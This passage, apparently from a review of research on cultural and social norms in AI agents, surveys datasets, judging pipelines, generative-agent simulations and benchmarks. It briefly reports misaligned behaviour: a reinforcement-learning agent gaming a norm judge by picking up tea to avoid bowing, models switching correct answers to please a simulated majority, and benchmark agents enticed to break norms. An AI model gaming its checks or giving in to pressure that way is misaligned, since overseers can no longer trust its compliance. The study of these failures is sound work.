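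Designers may also misjudge how a dimension looks in practice. Degens, Endrass and colleagues ran two experiments in which they tried to portray masculinity and femininity through virtual characters. They warn that users may not understand the designer's intent, partly because designers have their own cultural background. For example, a Dutch designer's idea of collectivist politeness might seem cold to a Portuguese player.

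Kochanowicz, Tan and Thalmann raise a more fundamental objection in their 2013 conference paper, *Enabling Generative, Emergent Artificial Culture*. They argue that writing a collectivism score directly into agents oversimplifies culture and prevents it from emerging from the agents' own psychology. Sociologists measure such scores from the behaviour of real groups, and Kochanowicz and colleagues want modellers to do the same with simulated groups, so that the score is a result of the simulation.

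Whether this objection matters depends on what the agents are for. A researcher who wants to know how a society becomes collectivist can't find this out from agents that start with a collectivism score of 73. But designers of a training game want to choose the culture in advance, and players couldn't learn the culture's rules if the characters kept developing new ones.

Kochanowicz and colleagues' alternative doesn't reduce the writing either. Their agents have a network of roles, values, norms, situations and group stereotypes that activate one another. They built one demonstration character, a religious militant who is benevolent among friends, stiff at work and aggressive when he thinks someone has insulted his faith. The network handles context well, since a joke he would otherwise find harmless can become a serious insult when religious friends are present. But this one character needed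 about 40 elements and 400 connections, and the researchers suggested that future versions might have to learn them from examples. CAB's whole test culture has far fewer links, with the character's connections outnumbering them nearly six to one.

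## Can links be learned from data or supplied by a language model?

Learning links from data requires many examples. Around 2020, language-processing researchers began collecting hundreds of thousands of human judgements of everyday behaviour, mostly to train language models.

### Rules of thumb from Reddit and Dear Abby

For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums (one for confessions, the other for people who want to know whether they behaved badly), the American advice column Dear Abby, and a collection of short everyday stories. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The researchers told them to explain good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old.

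Workers then split each rule into an action and a judgement and labelled it in 12 ways. Three of the labels are close to what an agent needs for an action-norm link. For these, workers rated the action from very bad (−2) to very good (+2), estimated how many people would agree, from almost nobody (0) to nearly everybody (4), and recorded how much cultural pressure they felt to do the thing or avoid it.

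An agent should keep the first two numbers apart, as Malle and colleagues recommended for strength and prevalence. Forbes and colleagues multiply them to draw a graph, but the product can be the same for very different norms. A slightly rude act that nearly everybody condemns gets −1 × 4 = −4. An act that half of people consider very bad, and that could start a fight, also gets −2 × 2 = −4.

Several rules can also apply to one situation. For "punching a friend who stole from me", the rules are that injuring people is unacceptable, that people shouldn't steal, that betraying a friend is bad, and that wanting revenge is OK. The labels give each rule a strength, but an agent still needs a method for combining the rules.

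The rules describe English-speaking cultures in North America. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of some acts, such as greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek, vary drastically between cultures. The public version of the dataset also omits the workers' demographic details. For *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), researchers reused 400 of the rules, each labelled by 50 workers, and had to ask the dataset's creators for the workers' age, gender and income.

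### One behaviour, many settings

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NormBank*, reversed the procedure. They gave workers a behaviour and a setting, and asked for circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. The entries for drinking coffee look roughly like this:

| Setting | Who drinks the coffee | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Café | a customer | expected |
| Café | a barista at work | unexpected |
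| Classroom | a child | unexpected |

NormBank has 155,000 norms of this kind, with an average of 2.6 circumstances each. It shows why adding up separate weights can fail. People can usually drink soda while working, and a waiter can usually drink soda, but a waiter shouldn't drink soda while working. A system that added a weight for "waiter" to a weight for "working" would miss this.

The workers were English speakers living in the United States in 2022. They could choose a country as one of the circumstances, so they also wrote the entries about other countries. One worker, who apparently knew the tradition, labelled honouring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year normal, while another labelled it unexpected.

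When other people checked a sample of NormBank's situations, a majority judged only 55% fully correct. Situations written by a version of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, got 61% in the same evaluation. This doesn't make GPT-3 the better source, because it tended to describe typical situations, while Ziems and colleagues had asked their workers for unusual ones. But by 2023, a model without special training for the task was already close to paid workers.

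Designers usually train a model on these collections and have the agent query it, rather than looking up entries while the agent is running. Delphi, for example, was trained on Social Chemistry 101 and similar collections. It takes a one-sentence description of a situation and returns a judgement such as "rude", "OK" or "expected". *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) describes work in which an agent used Delphi's judgements to learn to narrow its choice of actions. The norms the agent learned therefore came indirectly from crowd workers' reactions to situations like those on Reddit.

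Such a model also makes errors when descriptions are short. Ziems and colleagues found that Delphi judged yelling negatively, although yelling is normal on a roller coaster. The description didn't specify the setting, and Delphi's judgment apparently reflected a more typical one.

### Learning from a judge's verdicts

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and gradually prefers those that earn more reward. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (Riedl and Harrison, 2016) was an early proposal to reward agents for behaving like the characters in stories. A robot that has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy might do so fastest by stealing it, but in most people's stories about this errand, the customer waits in line and pays. An agent trained this way learns the usual order of events, which may include steps that nobody would mind it skipping.

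A more recent approach has a separate program judge the agent's behaviour. Alcaraz calls his version π-NoCCHIO, after Pinocchio, whom he describes as an agent that will do anything for a reward. The role of Jiminy Cricket, the puppet's conscience, goes to a set of advisors that argue about which norms apply. The pipeline combines three earlier systems. In the first, Jiminy, stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police argue about what the agent may do. In the second, AJAR, judging agents turn their verdicts into a number and combine it with the reward for the task. In the third, NGRL, the environment attaches labels to each situation, and rules determine which labels amount to a violation.

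With the robot that serves hot tea in Osaka, such a pipeline would work as follows:

1. The program lists the facts of the situation: the robot has just met a host, it is carrying tea, and there is a table beside it.
2. One advisor argues that the robot must bow. Another replies that a robot carrying hot tea need not bow. A third replies that this robot can put the tray down on the table.
3. The third argument defeats the second, so the duty to bow is back in force.
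4. If the robot doesn't bow, the judge reports a violation, and the robot gets less reward.
5. The robot lowers its estimate of how good it is to skip the bow in situations like this one.

The greeting example with a penalty of 4 shows how the last step changes behaviour. The robot initially values skipping the greeting at 10 and bowing at 9, but the penalty reduces the actual value of skipping to 6. Suppose the robot moves its estimate for skipping a fifth of the way towards each outcome it experiences. The estimate falls to 9.2 after one violation and to 8.56 after a second, which makes bowing the better choice. Because the robot has to offend two hosts to learn this, a designer would want to train it with simulated hosts.

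This approach spares people from linking each movement of the robot's motors to a norm. The robot learns by practice which movements lead to a violation, while the norms and the arguments about exceptions remain readable. But somebody has to supply those arguments, so the thesis adds an algorithm that extracts them from data.

Exceptions also create a problem that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. If carrying tea cancels the duty to bow, a robot that has a reason to avoid bowing may learn to pick up a cup of tea whenever a host approaches, and the judge would find no violation. Penalising robots that pick up tea before meeting a host wouldn't work, because some of them will be serving tea. When testing remedies, Alcaraz distinguishes cases where the agent has a second goal that would cancel the norm anyway from cases where it doesn't.

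### Asking a language model at the moment of choice

Savarimuthu and colleagues propose that an agent should ask a language model about norms when it needs them. They describe three abilities. *Norm discovery* means finding out which norms a society has, *norm reasoning* includes working out which of them apply and whether an action would break them, and *norm conformance* means choosing an action that complies.

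In their example, a robot called Rosie looks after a child under three, who asks for a large pair of scissors to cut paper. Rosie has some general norms but none about scissors. It queries its language model about whether fetching them would break any norms, and the model lists two. Rosie then queries the model for an alternative that still gives the child what he wants, and the model outputs a plan to ask his mother whether he may use safety scissors. Rosie tells the child this, carries out the plan, and stores the new, more specific norms so that it doesn't have to query the model again.

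This could save a lot of writing. The larger assistant needed 378,000 links because its designer had to cover every combination of action, context and culture in advance. An assistant that asked for judgements on 50 new situations a day would need only about 18,000 in its first year, all for situations that had come up in use.

However, storing the model's answers brings back part of the old problem. If Rosie remembers "ask his mother before giving him scissors" without the child's age, it will still ask her when he is twelve. The robot has to store the reasons with each answer, or consult the model again when something relevant changes. Recognising a relevant change takes some of the judgement that the robot needed the model for.

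The proposal outlines a vision for future work, and its scissors scene is an illustration rather than an experiment. Savarimuthu and colleagues also point out that a language model outputs words, which another part of the program must translate into actions the robot can perform.

### How a smoker in Smallville changed his plans

*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui et al., 2024) presents CRSEC, a working system in which language models handle norms at every stage. The name comes from the system's four modules: creation and representation, spreading, evaluation, and compliance.

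*Creation and representation* gives a few agents, called norm entrepreneurs, some norms to campaign for. A language model writes these norms to fit each agent's character. Each norm is a record with five items, for example:

⟨"no smoking indoors", 90, injunctive, active, valid⟩

The number is the norm's importance from 1 to 100 (90 is an example). "Injunctive" means the norm is about what people ought to do, unlike a "descriptive" norm, which is about what they usually do. The last two items record whether the agent currently uses the norm and whether it has passed the system's checks.

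*Spreading* passes norms on through conversation and observation. *Evaluation* checks each new norm and occasionally merges several specific norms into a general one. *Compliance* includes the agent's norms in the prompt when a language model writes the agent's plans.

Ren and colleagues tested CRSEC in Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are run by language models, here GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used ten agents, three of them norm entrepreneurs, and concentrated on the town's café. One agent, Carlos, liked to smoke wherever he pleased. His change of habits went like this:

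1. At 9:00 on the first day, Tamara, who is sensitive to smoke, saw Carlos smoking in the café and told him about the harm it does. He apologised and put out his cigarette.
2. Twelve minutes later he was smoking in the café again. Abigail, a norm entrepreneur, noticed and told him that the café strictly prohibited it.
3. A language model extracted the norm against indoor smoking from what Carlos had heard.
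4. CRSEC checked that the norm matched its source, that Carlos didn't already have it, that its type was right, and that it didn't conflict with his other norms. At 9:17 it entered his database as active and valid.
5. On the second day, the model wrote Carlos's plans with this norm in the prompt, and he no longer smoked indoors. He even reminded another agent, Sam, of the rule.

The language model links "no smoking indoors" to lighting a cigarette in a café each time it compares an agent's observations or plans with its norms. The database does not store this link. The model could presumably do the same for a pipe or a cigar without anyone writing another entry.

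Ren and colleagues ran the experiment five times, with each run covering two simulated days. In every run, all ten agents adopted and followed "no smoking indoors" and "be quiet in public". Tipping after meals also became a norm in every run, but only towards the end of the second day. Conflicts between agents rose at first and then almost disappeared.

This is good evidence that the modules work together. It is weaker evidence that the agents learned a norm from one another, because GPT-4's training data already included a great deal about indoor smoking. Carlos may have been easy to persuade because the model behind him already associated his habit with bad manners. All three entrepreneurs also opposed indoor smoking. The evidence for learning would be stronger if they had promoted smoking in the café and persuaded everybody.

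Thirty people then evaluated the system. Each read one agent's description, watched a replay of its two days, and rated samples of the language model's work from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.63. Plans and actions scored about 6.4 for fitting the agents' norms, while the checks on new norms scored 5.14. The evaluators noticed that nearly every norm had an importance between 80 and 100.

That is a serious weakness for an agent that has to weigh norms against each other. If being quiet gets 85 and not smoking gets 90, a weighted sum will treat laughing loudly as almost as bad as smoking a cigar. The language model seems to get the sign of a link right much more reliably than its size.

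The conflict check has a drawback too, because it rejects any new norm that contradicts one already stored. It would stop two authors' rules about teasing friends from cancelling each other out. But an agent that has stored "greet people with a bow", with no mention of Japan, would reject "greet people with a handshake" after moving to Karlsruhe.

Finally, this judging is expensive. A run took about seven days and cost more than $500, or over $25 per agent for each simulated day. Language model prices have changed since then, but a computer can add up CAB's 68 links in almost no time.

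### Does an agent need stored norms?

If a language model already connects cigarettes with smoking bans, it may not need the record in the database either. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. In their account, someone deciding what to do in effect works out what sort of situation they are in and who they are in it, then does what someone like that would do there.

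In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden works the same way, but it would probably have a stronger effect and come to mind whenever she saw an apple. If the banana were a plate, she wouldn't need to remember not to eat it, because she learned long ago that plates aren't food.

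Leibo and colleagues call norms that people can put into words *explicit*. People store new explicit norms as memories, which influence their actions when recalled. *Implicit* norms, such as how far to stand from someone in conversation, are hard to state as rules. In a language model, they correspond to the weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Repetition can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one.

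In this theory, a sanction is information that changes which continuation is more likely. Suppose Carlos would light a cigarette in the café with probability 0.6 and step outside with probability 0.4. After Abigail's rebuke, the probabilities might be 0.1 and 0.9. The theory doesn't give Carlos a score from which the rebuke could subtract a penalty.

The main argument for the theory is that it needs fewer assumptions. In a model that maximises a score, somebody has to choose the weights, and small changes to them can reverse the result. Fritz's reaction to the whisky reversed when his weight for not being corrupt crossed 0.24. Pattern completion needs no weights of this kind, and Leibo and colleagues argue that it can imitate careful calculation where people have learned that calculating is the proper way to decide.

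But a language model also contains billions of numbers, and nobody can look up the one for whisky. The theory removes the need to write links by hand, but it also makes them unreadable. That may not matter for a theory of human behaviour, since nobody can read the links in people's heads either. It does matter to the developer of a care robot, who has to find out why the robot embarrassed a resident and make sure it doesn't do so again.

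Predicting what people do can also lead to the wrong behaviour. An agent that did what people usually do after a dinner party wouldn't send a thank-you note in circles where everyone ought to but hardly anyone does. Leibo and colleagues partly address this by defining norms in terms of what a community sanctions rather than what is common. An agent that remembered people complaining about missing notes might send one.

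Li and colleagues provide some evidence that a current model can tell an enforced rule from a habit. They took eight invented norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had inferred and followed perfectly, and gave all the other agents in the simulation a habit that nobody enforced. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. Adding the habit lowered its score on the other two.

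*LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) takes a position between these views. It proposes giving each agent a description of its character, because a role such as "waiter" is too abstract to guide behaviour and a list of rules leaves out style and attitude. The agent also needs norms, memory and a model of its relationships. Alice fits this account fairly well, since the prohibition on apples affects her only because it is stored in her memory. So even in the theory of Leibo and colleagues, a new or local norm has to be written down somewhere.

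### Norms that nobody put in

Anagnou and Salge object to this whole line of work for a different reason. They say that systems such as CRSEC are a promising way to make agents behave well, but show only what happens to norms that researchers put in. Groups of language models may also form their own norms, and checking whether the agents obey human norms won't reveal them.

Experiments can test both of their conditions for a norm, which are that members maintain it and that similar groups could have settled on something else. To test the first, researchers stop members from rewarding or punishing one another and see whether the regularity disappears. A regularity that persists still counts as a norm if the group enforced it earlier and its members have since internalised it. To test the second, researchers start the group again several times and compare the outcomes.

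Language models met both conditions in an experiment called the naming game. Researchers repeatedly paired up agents from a group of 24 and had each choose one of ten names. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The group settled on a shared name, and different runs settled on different names, though some names were chosen more often than others. A follow-up study with two names found that the outcome varied only up to a certain group size, which ranged from two agents to around ten thousand. Above that size, every group that reached agreement chose the same name, so the shared name no longer counts as a norm.

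The Smallville norms look doubtful for the same reason, since all five runs ended with norms for tipping, keeping quiet and not smoking. Tipping is the most interesting case because five agents started in favour of it and five against. Ren and colleagues credit the norm entrepreneurs, two of whom supported tipping while one opposed it. A bias towards tipping in the language model would have produced the same result, and five runs can't distinguish between the two explanations.

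In the naming game, the researchers told the agents to collect points. Outside the laboratory, agents may act as if other things mattered to them because of patterns in their training data. Anagnou and Salge call these *emulated stakes*. For example, language models change correct answers to agree with a simulated majority, although nobody in the simulation can reward them for it. In another study, language models chose product descriptions written by language models over those written by people more often than human raters did. A shopping assistant that follows all its specified norms could therefore still favour some sellers by a standard its designer never chose.

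Researchers could test whether the Smallville agents maintain their norms by preventing them from commenting on each other's behaviour. If Carlos stopped smoking indoors anyway, the norm would have come from the model's training, not from Abigail.

### From learned cases to new ones

An agent that learns from cases will soon meet new ones. Forbes and colleagues tested how well models handle this by having them write rules of thumb for situations they hadn't seen in training. On a scale from 1 to 3, people gave the best model about 2.8 for relevance, compared with about 1.2 for rules picked at random. The models had much more trouble writing an action to fit a given judgement, such as "very bad", and the best score for matching it was 0.51 out of 1. These models are long out of date, but they had the same difficulty as CRSEC, which produced sensible norms but attached numbers to them that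 didn't make sense.

Ziems and colleagues tested models on combinations of setting and behaviour that they had withheld from training. The best model matched the workers' labels of expected, okay or unexpected in 75% of cases, though other people often disagreed with those labels. Further training on NormBank also raised a model's accuracy on a separate test of moral dilemmas from 64% to 71%, but by only 0.4 points on a test about real-life anecdotes.

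In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared ways of training the company's older Claude language models to behave well. Training on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Teaching the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped.

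The results of Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a designer who trained an agent on a thousand etiquette questions and tested it on a hundred similar ones could easily overestimate how politely it would behave. This evidence is indirect, because they did not study cultural norms such as those for greetings or gifts.

Learning the reasons behind norms would help with some kinds of etiquette more than others. An agent that understands why people lower their voices in a library can work out that it should also silence its motors. But it can't work out whether people in an unfamiliar town bow or shake hands by reasoning about respect or using Hofstede's scores. For norms of that kind, the agent needs a case from the town, a person to ask, or a chance to watch.

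### When the lessons are out of date

Norms learned from training data can be out of date. NormBank's entries date from 2022, and Ziems and colleagues say they have no data on how quickly it will become unreliable. Leibo and colleagues give the more extreme example of a model trained only on text from 1950, which would have very different implicit norms about gender and authority from one trained on text from 2025. A model trained on both has to infer which norms apply today, since older text isn't labelled as outdated.

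Savarimuthu and colleagues recognise that training a model on a set of norms fixes those norms in the model. They suggest storing newly discovered norms in the agent's memory to avoid retraining the model each time. For example, an agent could infer a new norm when people scold it.

The theory of Leibo and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that this will be enough. They argue that implicit norms usually win when they conflict with explicit ones, and that changing a model's weights changes its behaviour much more robustly than giving it instructions. An agent whose weights were learned from decades of handshakes may still put out its hand, despite a note in its memory that people here have stopped shaking hands. Retraining would fix this, but an agent that needs retraining for every change in manners has the same maintenance problem as a hand-written culture file.

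An outdated assistant may also slow down the people who use it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled this mathematically. Each simulated person has a personal assistant that keeps a record of the person's values. At every step the assistant updates its record (M) towards the person's current values (V), and the person moves partly towards the assistant's record and partly towards the values that now work best in society (E). Without the model's random changes and the influence of friends, the equations are:

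new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Here λ is how fast the assistant updates, α is how strongly it influences the person, and w is how fast the person learns from society. Suppose society's view of some behaviour, such as using a phone at dinner, suddenly moves from 0 to 1 while the person and the assistant are still at 0. With illustrative values of α = 0.4 and w = 0.1, the person's view develops as follows:

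| Assistant | After 10 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 1 |
| Updates quickly (λ = 0.5) | 0.45 | 1 |
| Updates slowly (λ = 0.05) | 0.24 | 1 |
| Never updates (λ = 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A person whose assistant never updates gets stuck a fifth of the way to the new norm. Tomašev and colleagues call this *value lock-in*. The person may not notice, because in the model people keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if both now disagree with everybody else.

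The conclusion depends on the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past values. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models shifted people's opinions, but those models argued for particular views rather than quietly repeating the user's own. Their mathematical model also assumes that society's current values work best. An assistant that updated quickly would help its user keep up with a new norm of shunning a neighbour as readily as a new norm about phones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change is sometimes morally necessary, but such resistance counts as a loss in their equations.

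## How well do language-model agents follow cultural norms in tests?

Language models have usually done better at answering questions about etiquette than at following it while carrying out a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early example, the 2024 benchmark CASA, in which agents visited shopping sites and discussion forums. The agents noticed under 10% of what they should have and had violation rates above 40%. The same kind of model did considerably better when not acting as an agent.

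The 2026 papers on this question tested models from GPT-4o, which was already old by then, to Claude Opus 5. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a better guide to which parts of the task are hard than to how well the best current model would do.

### Stories and comic strips

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* tested five models that accept both text and images: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers chose five norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a line, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person. They wrote six stories for each norm with GPT-4o's help. In two, someone follows the norm and either is or isn't praised. In three, someone breaks it and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the sixth, which involves a metanorm (a norm about enforcing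 norms), a bystander scolds the offender and scolds the other bystanders for not objecting.

The models got each story both as about 100 words of text and as a four-panel comic strip. They answered eight questions, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it. Average accuracy was 95.3% for text and 83.6% for comics. GPT-4o did best, with 98.8% for text and 92.5% for comics, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92% and 76.7%. The metanorm stories were the hardest, with a median accuracy of 75% across both formats, compared with 95.8% for ordinary violations. In the comics, the models also had trouble with praise and with offering a seat.

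These scores are easier to reach than they look. Six of the eight questions have yes-or-no answers, and the stories are designed so that "no" is correct for 25 of the 36 yes-or-no questions about each norm. A program that always answered "no" would get 69% of them right.

Some of the errors on comics may come from the drawings, which GPT-4o produced. Two people from outside the project checked some of the strips, one those about knocking and the other those about standing in line. Each agreed with the researchers on 46 of 48 answers, so those strips were evidently readable. No outsider checked the strips about offering a seat, on which the models did worst.

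The questions also made it clear that a norm was involved, a hint that a robot doesn't get when it arrives at a counter with a line in front of it.

### Norms that nobody mentions

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) removes the hint and gives models ordinary errands in a simulated world, such as mopping a floor, finding a friend's lost ball or collecting a toy bear from a pickup point. Each errand involves a norm that the instructions don't mention. The mop has a place where it belongs, the ball is in somebody's bedroom, and people are already waiting at the pickup point. In all 550 scenarios, 50 for each of eleven types of task, the agent can reach its goal with or without breaking the norm.

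The model receives an image of the scene from the agent's viewpoint and a second image that labels the objects, then writes a list of actions such as "move to object", "speak to" or "knock on door". Separate rules then score whether the agent reached the goal and whether it followed the norm. An agent that jumps the line violates the norm even if it gets the bear.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each did every scenario under three sets of instructions. To get the agent to a trash bin across the road, the first version just states the errand. The second adds a general reminder to follow traffic rules, and the third tells the agent to use the crosswalk. The table gives the results as percentages of all trials:

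| | No hint | General reminder | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the norm** | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 |
| **Followed the norm and reached the goal** | 20.3 | 34.5 | 50.6 |
| **Failed because it didn't identify the norm** | 47.3 | 32.8 | 12.5 |
| **Failed by sacrificing the goal or the norm** | 6.8 | 18.0 | 21.9 |

With no hint, the agents reached the goal in 67.4% of trials. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was reaching the goal but breaking the norm.

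A general reminder doesn't contain the rule, so an agent that complies more often after reading one must already have learned the rule. When another person was close to a toy the agent was trying to get, the reminder raised compliance from 38% to 90%. Compliance with the rule about washing used dishes stayed at 0% after the reminder and rose to 42.7% only when the instructions included the rule.

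Agents often failed to follow a norm even when given the exact rule. They used the crosswalk in 37.3% of trials without a hint and in 38.7% when told to use it. All three models surely have information about crosswalks, so the problem was probably in turning the rule into movements. The basic walking action takes the agent to a named object, so to use the crosswalk, the model has to choose it as a stop on the way.

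The last two rows of the table are less certain than the first two. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, assigned the reasons for failure, and a researcher who checked 120 of them agreed with 97. The researcher could see the model's answer while checking, which may have raised the agreement.

### Not knowing a norm and not noticing that it applies

Zhao and colleagues then used only Gemini 3 Pro and varied the kind of help it received:

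| Help | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A norm suggested by a trained predictor | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Retrieving norms from NormBank raised the model's compliance by only 2.9 points, while describing the scene raised it by 45.5 points. If the model had lacked the norms, retrieving them should have helped more. For the pickup point, the description includes several people standing in an ordered line. The model already had a picture of the line and, presumably, the norm against jumping it, but it connected the two much more often when the line was also described in words.

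This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so the search may have missed the right ones. Some of the descriptions also come close to stating the norm. For example, the one about the friend's ball includes an instruction to consider whether to enter somebody else's bedroom. The general reminders are better evidence that noticing the norms was a large part of the problem, because they involved no search or scene description.

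NormAct was unlikely to detect gaps in a model's knowledge of norms, because most of the norms it tests are as familiar as turning off a tap. Models are more likely to lack knowledge of norms that differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports this kind of error, so a scene description may be of little use to a robot whose model is wrong about how people behave in the country it is in.

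A model may also have learned a norm correctly and still answer wrongly. *The Culture Within* (2026) examines what happens when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned about a country. For example, a model may have learned that people there don't open gifts immediately, but accept a prompt's claim that they do. The error would look the same as one caused by not having learned the norm, but teaching the model the norm again wouldn't fix it.

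NormPredictor, the trained predictor in the table, is a small model meant to help agents notice which norm applies. It takes the picture and the errand and writes a short description of what matters in the scene and the relevant norm. It named the right norm in 67.3% of scenarios, ranging from 34% for waiting in line to 100% for giving an elderly person priority. When the researchers withheld the picture from the predictor, the share of trials in which Gemini 3 Pro met both standards fell from 46.0% to 15.8%, so the predictor relied on the picture as well as the errand.

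But Zhao and colleagues had trained NormPredictor on 1,100 generated images of the same eleven types of task, so it mainly had to recognise which of eleven familiar norms was relevant. Nobody has tested it on other norms. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) divides the work similarly for text, with one model writing the applicable norms and others using them in their answers without further training. On one benchmark, SafeWorld, this scored 18.0 points higher for coverage and 14.1 higher for faithfulness than training the answering model directly. Both systems write the norm down before another model uses it, so a developer can see whether a rude action resulted from a wrong norm or from a failure to follow a correct one.

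### A day in town among bad influences

NormAct's errands are short, and nobody encourages the agent to misbehave. Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCultureBench*, put agents through a whole day in a simulated town of homes, schools, offices, restaurants and other places. The 1,000 residents have ages, jobs and nationalities drawn from census figures for Melbourne, and eleven cultures are represented. One resident at a time is the target, whose behaviour counts. A Vietnamese accountant's day might go as follows:

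1. At 7:00 a language model gives her a goal for the day and a list of tasks, each with a place and a time.
2. At each step, usually half an hour, she moves, talks, uses her phone, waits or does something the place allows, such as ordering food.
3. The town attaches norms to each place, taken from a collection called CultureBank. The ones that apply to her are those for Vietnamese people.
4. The other residents know these norms, and their instructions are to "entice the target agent into violating" them while remaining believable.
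5. After each step a verifier, Gemini 3 Pro, decides whether she has finished a task and which norms she has broken.

The violation score for a step is the number of norms broken divided by the number that apply. Every norm counts equally, so talking loudly raises the score as much as a grave insult. The same offence raises the score less where more norms apply. Breaking one norm gives 0.2 if five apply and 0.05 if twenty apply.

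Pham and colleagues ran nine models through 1,000 days each. The table shows average scores for six of them, where 1 is perfect, for interactions with people from one culture and from seven:

| Model | Tasks, one culture | Tasks, seven cultures | Norms, one culture | Norms, seven cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
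| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

In mixed company, most models kept completing their tasks but broke many more norms. Pham and colleagues conclude that agents sacrifice cultural appropriateness to complete tasks. The scores fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the agents hadn't noticed the norms. To show a trade-off, the researchers would have to compare norms that interfere with a task with norms that don't.

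The target's instructions may also have contributed. They include no norms and call for realistic behaviour, adding that "you don't need to be polite all the time". An agent that followed this advice would lose points.

Scores may also fall in mixed company because the verifier applies the norms of the target's own nationality, whoever else is present. If the Vietnamese accountant adapts to her Greek colleagues' manners at lunch, she may break Vietnamese norms and get a worse score for being considerate. The fall is also uneven. Qwen3-32B scored 0.36 for norms with five cultures, 0.56 with six and 0.32 with seven, which suggests that few interactions involved so many cultures.

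Scores also varied by place. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.78 for norms in apartments and parks, but 0.58 in hospitals and 0.59 in restaurants. Pham and colleagues suggest that scores were higher in apartments because people at home mostly deal with relatives from the same culture, and in parks because little is at stake there.

Models from the same developer had similar strengths and weaknesses across cultures. Pham and colleagues found a bias towards cultures such as British, German and Chinese, while scores for Scottish and Filipino residents were notably low. The benchmark has only 346 Scottish norms but 3,369 Filipino ones, more than for any other culture except English, so the number of norms doesn't explain the low scores.

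Another test produced a different order. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) had six small open models talk to characters from China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. Scores were highest for New Zealand and lowest for China and Japan. The two tests used different models, norms and verifiers, and changing any of these might change either ranking.

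### Learning an unfamiliar rule

Liu and colleagues mainly studied whether a model can learn norms from experience. In their conversations, the other character grants a request only if the learner has followed the relevant norm. A verifier then scores the learner −1, 0 or 1. In the most successful method, the learner wrote down what it had inferred after each conversation and reread these notes before a similar one. This raised the average score of Gemma4-E4B, the best of the six models, from 0.13 to 0.34.

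Inferring a norm accurately didn't guarantee that a model would follow it. The two Gemma models inferred norms about equally close to the true ones, yet the larger model scored 0.34 and the smaller only 0.16. Liu and colleagues call this an inference-execution gap. It resembles the crosswalk problem in NormAct, where agents were given the rule but still crossed elsewhere. The two Qwen models also inferred norms about equally accurately, but there the larger model scored slightly lower, 0.01 against 0.05.

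NormGym's norms are invented, so no model can have learned them in training. Li and colleagues report that after 200 steps among agents who enforced a norm, Claude Opus 5 completed 55.3% of its test errands without a violation, compared with 44.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human score was 88%, but it counts only the best of about four participants for each norm, so a typical person would do worse.

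The models learned mostly from being penalised themselves, less from seeing others penalised, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep a minimum distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without penalty, but revised its belief only when it was penalised for a move of its own. Even after watching the staff for weeks, a care robot that learned this way would have to offend residents to learn what offends them.

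Li and colleagues wrote the norms as code, so they could also be sure that each recorded violation was correct. With real etiquette, someone has to judge whether an action broke a norm.

### Who checks the verifier?

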